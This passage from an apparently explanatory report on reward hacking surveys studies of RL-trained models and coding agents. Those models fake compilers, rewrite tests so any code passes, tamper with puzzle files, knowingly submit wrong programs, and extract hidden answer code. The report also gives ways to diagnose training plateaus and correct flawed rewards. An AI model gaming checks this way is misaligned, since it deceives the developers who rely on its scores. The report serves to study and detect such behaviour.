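Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the settings, but this did not prevent the harm. Some of the falls in true reward depend on how it was defined. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was based on the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk further by giving more insulin, which cost more than it saved in hospital visits. Many people would still prefer the lower risk. In one version of the Atari game, larger networks flew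 better, which raised both rewards.

Recent coding agents seem to show the opposite pattern. The main benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built has 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. An agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. The measure of reward hacking is the gap between the two pass rates:

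gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones, as ranked by a general-knowledge exam called MMLU, had smaller gaps.

When every model scores close to 100 percent on the visible tests, however, the gap is roughly the share of hidden tests that a model fails. The finding then means roughly that stronger models write better programs. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as a sign of reward hacking, whereas Khalifa and colleagues point out that ordinary mistakes can also make a program pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. The second view fits the evidence better, because Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. More often, features worked separately but not together, as in a database program that passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones.

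In one extreme case, though, an agent deliberately produced a fake compiler that stored the answers to the visible tests. It passed 97 percent of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program selected the fake because its visible score was higher.

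The gap also grew with the size of the task. For every tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The fitted trend explained only about a fifth of the variation.

This may be partly because the tests did not grow with the programs. The longest tasks had reference solutions about nine times as long as the shortest ones, but both averaged slightly more than 50 visible tests. The number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. A stronger model may handle more interactions in a program of a given size, yet leave more of them broken if developers use it to attempt a much larger program.

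The results of Pan and colleagues are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues because the two studies involve different kinds of flaw. A correct program passes all the visible tests, so an agent that gets better at programming can reach the top score by doing what the developers intended. In the traffic simulation, stopping the car earned more than letting it merge, so a better optimiser moved away from the intended behaviour. The traffic networks also learned only from observations and rewards, while the coding agents had a written specification and knowledge from pre-training, and nobody trained them further on these tests.

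Yao and colleagues tested the effect of model size more directly by training models of several sizes on the same flawed rewards. The table gives the share of outputs that the judge classed as reward hacking. The second reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer.

| Parameters | Reward for form alone | Reward that also checks the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
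| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models hacked less under both rewards. Even at 32 billion parameters, though, the reward for form alone made 54.9 percent of answers worse than before reinforcement learning. With the better reward, answers improved on average at every size, but 26.4 percent of the largest model's answers still got worse.

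Whether a wrong target harms larger models more can depend on the training algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues highly rewarded one fixed refusal and penalized every other response. Under the RLOO algorithm, the share of harmless questions that got a worse answer than before training rose from 79.5 percent at 2 billion parameters to 86.1 percent at 8 billion. Under DAPO, it fell from 78.2 to 73.9 percent.

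Very small models may be too weak to exploit a flaw. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming-contest problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. A complete set gave the true reward. By the end of training, 8 percent of answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters passed the incomplete set but failed almost all the tests in the complete one, compared with 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion.

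Beigi and colleagues also showed the models a fixed set of exploiting answers and asked whether each was right, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the problem. The smallest model clearly addressed all three questions for 10 percent of the answers, compared with 62 and 78 percent for the larger two. Exploitation and the ability to explain it therefore appeared together between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, though three sizes cannot show how sharp the threshold is. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters exploited the tests in 48 percent of its answers, so Llama-3.1-8B's resistance to tampering with the puzzles probably does not extend to all exploits.

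Exploitation may therefore be most common in models that are strong enough to carry out an exploit but not strong enough to do the task reliably. If an exploit works 90 percent of the time and honest work 20 percent, the difference, e − h, is 0.7. For a stronger model with rates of 100 and 95 percent, the difference is 0.05, so from the same starting share the exploit spreads one-fourteenth as fast. It still spreads, and a long enough run could erase the stronger model's advantage. None of these experiments shows the whole pattern in one setting.

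### When progress on the task stalls

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested whether models cheat because they earn too little reward honestly. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (about 3 billion) on medium and hard programming problems. The models could rewrite the tests, but no instruction suggested doing so.

Both models went through the same three phases in each of five runs. For about the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked their solutions, and the solutions failed. From then until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems and rarely succeeded. They then went back to rewriting the tests, now so that any solution would pass, and this soon became their main behavior.

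Wu and Tang varied the honest reward by limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, the honest phase got shorter and exploitation returned sooner in both models. With easier problems and no limit, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving the problems honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, returned to exploitation.

The limit on correct answers is the better test because it changes the reward for honest work without changing the problems. It supports a narrower claim than the one about plateaus, namely that the low reward for honest work mattered. A model can level off at a high success rate as well as a low one, and a model stuck at 95 percent has much less to gain from an exploit than one stuck at 10 percent. The same comparison fits the keyword experiments of Egashira and colleagues, in which the models ignored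 a trigger that worked only half the time.

Khalifa and colleagues saw a related pattern in o4-mini, which sometimes tampered with the puzzle files when it could not find a correct solution. They also report that some of the models they trained began tampering after true reward had levelled off. But others switched to tampering even though they could already produce correct solutions, so exploitation does not require a plateau.

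A plateau can also be an early effect of the flawed reward. In the 14-billion-parameter model that Beigi and colleagues trained, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent, while the pass rate on the faulty tests rose to 86 percent. Clear exploits did not reach a sustained 25 percent of answers until about step 164. Between those steps, the model wrote more programs that passed the faulty tests but only some of the complete ones. The pass rate on the complete tests therefore started to fall well before clear exploits became common, but this order alone cannot show that the stall caused the exploits.

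### Knowing what the developers meant

One of the main objections to the argument about misdirected systems is that capable models may work out what their developers intended. There is some support for this, since stronger coding agents had smaller gaps and the large Qwen model completed laps in the text version of the boat race. But nobody had trained those models with rewards for exploiting the flaw. The objection holds only if a capable model keeps acting on the intended goal while training rewards it for doing something else.

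Beigi and colleagues classified the model's reasoning about the same exploiting answers at several points in training, and found that understanding and exploitation grew together.

| Training step | Treats the answer as correct | Acknowledges that it is incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 82% | 11% |
| 200 | 14% | 74% |

In one example from step 140, the model noted that its program did not solve the problem, predicted that the tests would accept it, and submitted it. A model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives its behaviour, but these results make it hard to explain the exploitation as a misunderstanding of the task.

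In a further experiment, Beigi and colleagues took a model that was exploiting faulty tests in about 40 percent of its answers and continued training it with complete tests. Exploitation fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, while the model's ability to recognise and explain exploits hardly changed. When they brought back the faulty tests after 80 steps, exploitation returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, whereas reaching that level in the original run had taken 164.

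The objection is therefore strongest when the model can reliably do the task as intended and gets as much reward for that as for the exploit. If the exploit keeps getting more reward, knowing what the developers meant does not protect the intended goal and may help the model find the exploit.

Even without such an incentive, a capable model can leave out something it presumably knows. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of 186,000 lines under human supervision, guided by a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the compiler passed 97.8 percent of their visible tests and 83.3 percent of their hidden ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice, which the compiler accepted instead of reporting an error. The suite used during development checked only that valid programs ran correctly.

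## How to find out why a model has stopped improving

A faulty test can make a model appear to have stopped improving, so developers should check the test before they look for a cause in the training. In 2026, audits found serious faults in several of the most widely used tests.

### Faults in the test

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, had slowed. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 percent had serious faults. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test file imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description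 didn't mention, so correct fixes that used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

About 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the set, are faulty. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6 percent, less than three points above the best score at the time. But some models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter the tests required. Faulty tests therefore lowered scores and leaked answers raised them, and the score alone doesn't show how large each effect was.

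OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited the 731 tasks in its public part. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check found 27.4 percent of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers found 34.1 percent. Scores had not plateaued, as the best had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 27.4 percent of the tasks are broken, only 72.6 percent are sound, so at least 7.7 points of the best score came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, it was at least 14.4 points. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

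FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, also had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a secondhand summary, adds that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. If so, the old version put the models in roughly the right order but understated how many problems they could solve.

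A test can also end before the model has finished working. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models more tokens per problem than evaluators usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Larger limit | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
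| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. A problem also counted as solved if any of a model's repeated submissions was right, which is a more generous standard than ordinary use. The two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept gaining as the limit rose, so a low limit can hide progress from one model to the next. McFadyen and colleagues add that caps on turns or time can produce the same false plateau.

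Sometimes the result depends mostly on a scoring decision. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measure starts with how long each task takes a human expert, then uses a curve fitted to the model's results to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

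| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same set of attempts. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement, and judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A developer using this test could reach very different conclusions about whether GPT-5.6 Sol had improved on its predecessor, depending on which estimate they chose.

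### Checking the proxy against a trusted standard

If the test holds up, the most informative next step is to sample outputs from versions of the model saved at different points in training and score them by a trusted standard, such as a panel of experts or, for software, a set of hidden tests like those in SpecBench. If proxy and true reward have both levelled off, the run has probably reached an ordinary limit. If the proxy keeps rising while true reward stays level or falls, this suggests that the model is being trained toward the wrong target.

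*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example of the second pattern. A process reward model scores each step of a model's work instead of only the result. When researchers trained an agent against one, the agent's process reward on validation data kept rising while its success rate peaked and then fell. They also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, and all the scores rose. Agreement between proxies trained on similar data is therefore weak evidence that the model is improving.

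Trusted labels are expensive, so it helps to know how many a comparison needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the sample size is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap²

For a gap of five points, or 0.05, this is roughly 3,140 times the variance. Suppose a model's true success rate rises from 60 to 65 percent. If the two versions answer different problems, the variance is 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.4675. If they answer the same problems, each problem contributes a difference of 1, 0 or −1. If one version succeeds and the other fails on 15 percent of those problems, the variance is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475.

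| Five-point gap to detect | Trusted labels needed |
| --- | --- |
| Between two versions on different problems | about 1,470 per version |
| Between two versions on the same problems | about 460 per version |
| Between proxy and true reward on the same answers, if they disagree on 10 percent | about 310 |
| Growth of that gap between two versions | about 600 per version |

The last row matters most for a stalled run, because the checker's scores may have been too high from the start, and a constant gap doesn't explain why progress stopped. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many labels.

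### Tests on the training run

Developers can fit a sigmoid to the run so far and extend it. If the run follows the extended curve, it has little more to gain from the same recipe. However, the curve describes only the proxy reward. If there are enough trusted scores, fitting a separate curve to them would show whether true reward is approaching a different level.

Restarting the run at a constant learning rate shows whether the model stopped improving because its updates had become too small. A second copy should train for the same number of steps at the old, shrinking rate, because extra steps alone may help. If the restart raises the proxy reward but not the performance it is meant to measure, small updates had been limiting how far the model could exploit the proxy.

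Developers can test the data in a similar way, by giving three copies of the model the same number of updates. The first copy trains on the old examples again, the second on new examples of the same kind, and the third on the old examples with a small share replaced by a different kind. The replacements might be answers marked by experts, or cases where the intended and unintended rules give different answers. If the first copy improves, the model hadn't finished learning from the old examples. If the second improves more, the model was short of data. If only the third improves, the old data probably contained a shared bias or didn't separate the intended rule from unintended ones. The developers have to score any new examples correctly, because scoring them with the old proxy would carry over its mistakes.

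Another test is to count the groups of answers in which every answer gets the same reward, since such groups produce no update. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call the share of such groups the advantage collapse rate and report rates of 28 to 45 percent across five model sizes. They point out that loss and accuracy curves can look stable while these groups waste much of the computation. In 245 runs, the rate early in training explained 62 percent of the variation in final accuracy. That correlation overstates how well the rate itself predicts accuracy, because the runs also differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect both. Their intervention is better evidence that equal rewards hold training back. When they added artificial values to the calculation of each group's average and spread, groups with equal rewards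 produced updates again, and accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points.

The average reward of the uniform groups helps show whether the model needs easier or harder problems. With eight answers per group, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time gets equal rewards in 66 percent of groups, and so does one that succeeds 95 percent of the time. A low average suggests the problems are too hard, and a high one suggests they are too easy. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), the uniform groups after training clustered near an average reward of 1. An average near 1 can also mean that the checker accepts nearly everything, so the trusted sample should include some of these groups.

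Training settings can also stop a model from improving. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few graphics processors, describes a run that stalled because the program excluded any answer cut off by the length limit, which is a common precaution. Most of the model's answers were legitimately long and hit the limit, so few answers in each group were left to learn from. Verma raised the limit to fix this.

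### Rewording and reading the outputs

If a proxy rewards style, rewording an answer without changing its content should lower its score. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tried this after training a small model on competition mathematics using only a process reward model's scores. The untrained model's average reward was 0.246 and the trained model's was 0.641. After rewording, the trained model's answers scored 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

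(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43 percent

Rewording can lower a score for reasons unrelated to the problem being tested for, so the test needs a control. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions, the vast majority of scores changed by less than 0.1.

The remaining 57 percent of the gain wasn't real progress either, because accuracy stayed below 4 percent. One of the two reward models encouraged elaborate but faulty reasoning. The other encouraged answers that avoided errors by containing almost nothing, and rewording those answers doesn't add content. The test therefore gives only a lower limit on how much of a gain is false.

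Another useful test is to pair each solution with the wrong question and check whether the reward model's score drops. When Tiwari and colleagues did this, one reward model's scores fell by about 0.8, but those of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B stayed mostly high. The Qwen model had resisted a direct search for strings of text that would inflate its scores, yet a policy trained against it still learned to produce the nearly empty answers, so a reward model that withstands one kind of attack may still fail another.

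Reading a few dozen outputs takes less work than any of these tests and sometimes shows the cause. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model trained against one reward model began to produce empty or extremely short responses at around iteration 30, and the reward model still scored them highly. Response length and KL divergence changed sharply at the same time. When the reward model had been trained differently, the responses instead put the whole solution into one long step, which a chart of length might not reveal.

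A model may still be cheating even if a sample of its work shows no sign of it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. It says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### What each cause should look like

The table shows the pattern each cause should produce when it acts alone. These patterns are predictions from the mechanisms, and real runs will often be less clear.

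| Test | Recipe near its limit | Rewards equal within groups | Proxy rewards the wrong thing | Data fit two rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted scores against proxy | Both level | Both level | Proxy rises, true reward is level or falls | Both high on familiar cases, true reward low on new kinds |
| Fitted curve, extended | Both follow it | Both may follow it | Proxy may follow it, true reward does not | Both follow it on familiar cases |
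| Constant learning rate | Both rise if updates were too small | Little change | Only the proxy rises | Little change on new kinds |
| More passes | Small gain at most | Little change | Only the proxy rises | Little change on new kinds |
| More data of the same kind | Helps if data were short | Little change | Only the proxy rises | Little change on new kinds |
| A little different data | Little change | Helps if the difficulty suits the model | Helps if correctly scored | Helps most |
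| Share of uniform groups | Varies | High | May rise as the checker accepts more | May rise as training reward nears its maximum |
| Rewording | Little change | Little change | Reward falls if the flaw concerns style | Little change |
| Reading outputs | Ordinary mistakes | Nearly all right or nearly all wrong | One unearned feature keeps recurring | Competent work towards the wrong end |

### An invented case

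This example and its numbers are invented. A company trains a model to answer tenants' questions about housing law. A second model, the judge, accepts or rejects each answer. Between steps 1,000 and 3,000, the share of answers that the judge accepts rises from 70 to 82 percent, but the trained model's score on an outside test stays at 61 percent.

The developers first check the test. Lawyers review 100 of the questions the model failed and find that the answer key is wrong for 8. The model failed 39 percent of the test, so correcting the key would raise its score from 61 percent to about 64 percent. That leaves plenty of room to improve, so the test isn't the main problem.

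The lawyers then mark the answers that both versions gave to the same 600 questions.

| | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge accepts | 420 (70%) | 492 (82%) |
| Lawyers accept | 378 (63%) | 372 (62%) |
| Judge accepts, lawyers reject | 54 | 126 |
| Judge rejects, lawyers accept | 12 | 6 |

The gap between judge and lawyers has grown by 13 points, from 7 to 20, with a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 95 percent interval of roughly 9 to 17. The true success rate has fallen by 1 point, with an interval of about 3 points either way. The proxy has therefore risen while true reward has stayed level, so the run has not merely slowed down.

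The share of uniform groups has risen from 25 to 45 percent, mostly because the judge accepts every answer in more of them. In 88 of the 126 wrongly accepted answers, the model cites a numbered legal clause that doesn't exist or doesn't apply, which may be why the judge accepted them.

To measure the effect of the citations, the developers have another model rewrite the answers to remove the citations and keep the advice the same. The judge's acceptance rate falls from 82 to 71 percent for the later version and from 70 to 68 percent for the earlier one. The gain between the two versions shrinks from 12 points to 3, so about three quarters of it came from the citations.

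Finally, they continue the run from step 3,000 in three ways, with the same number of updates each time, and the lawyers mark another 600 answers from each continuation.

| Continuation | Judge accepts | Lawyers accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same questions, constant learning rate | 84% | 61% |
| 10,000 new questions of the same kind | 84% | 62% |
| Same questions, judge retrained on 500 answers marked by lawyers | 74% | 67% |

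Only the third continuation improves the advice, by 5 points with an interval of about 2 to 8. So the judge's bias toward legal citations was the main reason true reward stopped rising. The case doesn't show how far a perfect judge could take the model, and the model may plateau again at 67 percent for a different reason. At five minutes each, the 3,500 marked answers needed for this diagnosis took about 290 hours of lawyers' time.

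### A search agent that levelled off

Verma describes a real plateau in enough detail to test the explanation. Verma's agent answered questions by searching for information and earned a reward only for a correct final answer. Its accuracy levelled off around step 2,000. It was still less accurate than Search-R1, a published search agent with 3 billion parameters, although Verma's model was larger.

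Verma blames the reward for giving the agent no guidance on when to search again or how to use what it found. As a result, training only strengthened the agent's existing habits, including answering from memory. Verma adds that answers were nearly always either right or wrong, so in many groups every answer received the same reward.

This doesn't explain why the agent fell below the baseline, because Search-R1 itself learned from a reward based only on the final answer. There is also direct evidence that the cap on turns was a cause, because it left the agent too few turns to finish questions that required several searches. When Verma raised the cap to four turns and resumed training with the same reward, accuracy on those questions rose by about 15 percentage points. The cap could even have encouraged the habit that Verma blames on the reward, because an agent that runs out of turns before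 it finishes searching does better to guess from memory.

Verma also rewrote the search tool description that the model receives, then continued the run from step 2,000 to step 2,650. Validation results improved strongly, while the training score barely changed. The extra 650 steps may explain some of the validation improvement. When Verma changed only the wording at test time, with no training, the best version gained about one point on average.

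The evidence on equal rewards is harder to interpret. Verma gave partial credit for partly correct answers, changed how the algorithm scaled its updates, and replaced groups with equal rewards with new ones. The plateau rose somewhat, but Verma made all three changes together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

Verma's first attempt to reward good search behaviour made the model less accurate, although it should have helped if the missing guidance was the main problem. The new reward added points for using retrieved text and subtracted points for wasteful searches, whether or not the final answer was right. By step 1,000 the training score had reached about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-back questions had fallen to 19.9 percent, from about 26.8 percent at step 500. When the run later broke down, Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but training broke down again,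 so the limit was an unlikely cause. A later version that counted search behaviour only when the answer was correct worked better, and a run with no behaviour rewards collapsed. These results suggest that guidance on searching can help to keep training stable, so Verma's explanation is probably partly right.

The turn cap is the most clearly supported cause, at least for questions that need several searches. No run used the original reward with the higher cap and the better tool description from the first step. If such a run beat the baseline, the reward would not have been the main obstacle. All the figures are Verma's own.

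### When the trusted standard is missing or flawed

Most of these tests need a trusted standard, and sometimes there isn't one. For example, nobody can quickly grade advice whose effects take years to appear, or a proof that few people can follow. In such cases, developers can still count uniform groups, reword outputs and restart the learning rate, but these tests can't show that true reward has stopped rising.

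Using other models as the standard is cheaper, but they may make the same mistakes as the proxy. Suppose a proxy wrongly accepts 20 percent of all answers and the judge model repeats three quarters of those mistakes. Comparing the two then shows a gap of 5 points instead of 20. Adding more judges may help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges are worth only about two independent votes. By the formula for correlated raters, that implies a correlation of about 0.44 between any two judges' errors.

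A standard can also get worse as the model improves. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, the share of wrong answers that a checker rejected fell from 68 to 17 percent as the models writing the answers became stronger. The checker also rejected 49 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest. Such a checker could make a model appear to stall just as it began to solve hard problems. Developers who rely on one need to retest it on the current model's answers, including answers to hard problems with known solutions.

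Several causes can also occur together, and one can hide the effect of fixing another. For example, a turn cap, equal rewards and a poor reward may all hold back the same agent, and correcting only the reward might produce no visible gain while the cap remains. A change that fails to help therefore doesn't rule out the cause it was meant to test. If there are only two or three possible causes, developers can change each one separately and then all of them together, which shows whether the effects depend on each other.

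## What to change instead of adding data or training

When training is moving a model towards the wrong thing, developers can change the information behind the reward, the way they compute the reward, how far or in which direction training moves the model, or the conditions of the run. Each change reduces only some kinds of error, and most need information from a source more reliable than the proxy.

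### Fresh judgements of the current model

Collecting comparisons in rounds lets the reward model learn from the kind of answers the policy currently writes. Developers first train a reward model on comparisons of the starting model's answers, then train the policy against it for a while. People then compare the updated policy's answers, and the developers retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons together before they resume training the policy.

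In the earlier invented example, an answer of ℓ hundred words had a true reward of 6ℓ − ℓ², and comparisons of answers between 100 and 200 words trained the reward model to score longer answers higher at every length. Suppose the developers can collect 1,000 comparisons. They spend 500 on those short answers, train until the policy writes 300 to 500 words, and spend the other 500 on its new answers. The shorter answer wins every new comparison. Together, the comparisons are evidence that length helps up to 200 words and hurts beyond 300, so the reward model's highest score should fall between 200 and 300 words, where the true reward is 8 to 9.

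A fixed dataset might contain the same evidence if it were much larger. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 from the starting model can concentrate on answers that made up e^(−10) of that model's outputs, or about one in 22,000. A thousand comparisons of the current policy's answers would then cover 2,000 such answers. Getting as many from the starting model would take about 44 million answers, or 22 million comparisons. This is the extreme case, because most policies don't concentrate so completely.

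It is less clear how much the rounds help in practice. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a large benefit, but they did not test that prediction. A fair test would use the same number of labels with and without the rounds.

In a related experiment, Cai and colleagues kept a rule-based checker as the main source of reward. Throughout training, they also had a small language model recheck a random sample of the answers the checker had just rejected. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

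| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rules alone | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Language model alone | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rules and second opinions | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Rules, second opinions and a correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

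Adding the language model's second opinions to the rules, without any other change, made three of the four models less accurate than the rules alone did, perhaps because the language model also accepted some wrong answers. All four models gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rules alone when Cai and colleagues also used the second opinions to estimate how often the checker rejected right answers, and corrected the updates accordingly.

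If the raters share a bias, fresh judgements may make that bias more harmful, because a policy trained on biased comparisons will produce more of the answers that the raters misjudge.

### Correcting for a checker's known errors

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 20 percent of right ones, at random. Cai and colleagues replace its verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with

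corrected reward = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. An accepted answer then earns 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. Right answers average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1, and wrong answers average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or 0. A perfect checker would give the same averages.

The corrected reward is a scaled and shifted copy of the original. GRPO would cancel this correction because it normalizes the rewards within each group, which removes any scaling or shift. Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected values directly into the update.

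They also propose a version that needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It weights the update for each accepted answer by FNR and for each rejected answer by FNR − 1, which here are 0.2 and −0.8. Right answers get an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones get 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and the probability they lose goes to right answers.

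In the hardest test, the checker accepted 20 percent of wrong answers and rejected 5 percent of right answers in some formats and 45 percent in others. Without a correction, training lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3 to 17.6 percent. Training with one correction raised it to 31.2 percent, and training with the other raised it to 31.9 percent. The corrected runs also bypassed GRPO's usual scaling, which may account for some of the gain.

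Measuring the error rates takes fairly few answers. About 250 that the developers know to be right are enough to estimate a false negative rate of 20 percent to within 5 points. Overestimating the rates harmed the version that divides by 1 − FPR − FNR, because dividing by a smaller number magnifies the noise. The other version was much less sensitive to overestimates.

Neither version can fix a checker error that the model has learned to trigger. Every accepted answer gets the same corrected value, so when a checker accepts anything containing "python", a wrong answer with that word gets the same value as a right answer.

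### Ensembles and worst-case proxies

Developers can also train several reward models and give less reward where the models disagree. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9, and another answer 3 each time. The first answer has the higher average, 3.4 to 3, because of one outlying score, but the second has the higher minimum, 3 to 2.

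With best-of-n sampling, using an ensemble gave up to about 30 percent more true reward than using a single reward model, and up to about 75 percent more when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With that many wrong labels, averaging still led to overoptimisation, but the other two methods did not. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, those two methods reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. An ensemble takes several times as much compute to train and run as one reward model. It can't correct mistakes that all its members make, and members that learn from the same biased labels will probably share the bias.

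Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider a much larger set of rewards. They include every reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy on the starting policy's behaviour, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst one. If all rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy, each reward in the set has the form

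R = rP + √(1 − r²) Z

where P is the proxy and Z is the part of the reward that the proxy misses. The worst Z is lowest where the policy has moved without raising the proxy. With that Z, the policy's gain over the starting policy is

r × E[P] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[P]²)

E[P] is the policy's average proxy reward. Like KL divergence, χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. It is the variance, under the starting policy, of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Raising the average proxy reward by E[P] requires a χ² of at least E[P]², so the formula penalises only movement beyond that minimum.

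Suppose r is 0.4 and a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the smallest possible value, the policy gains at least 0.4. If χ² is 1.5, the worst case is a loss of about 0.25 (0.4 − 0.92 × 0.71 ≈ −0.25).

Liu and colleagues tested this on a language model, using a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. The starting model's true reward was 15.97. It rose to 16.12 with an ensemble, 16.32 with worst-case training, and 16.51 with an older method by Laidlaw and colleagues that penalises all movement. But the older method's worst-case reward was far lower, at −1.84 compared with −0.10 for worst-case training. Worst-case training therefore gave up some true reward for protection against other rewards that might have been the true one. The older method also had an advantage because its settings were chosen using the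 true reward, which developers would not normally have.

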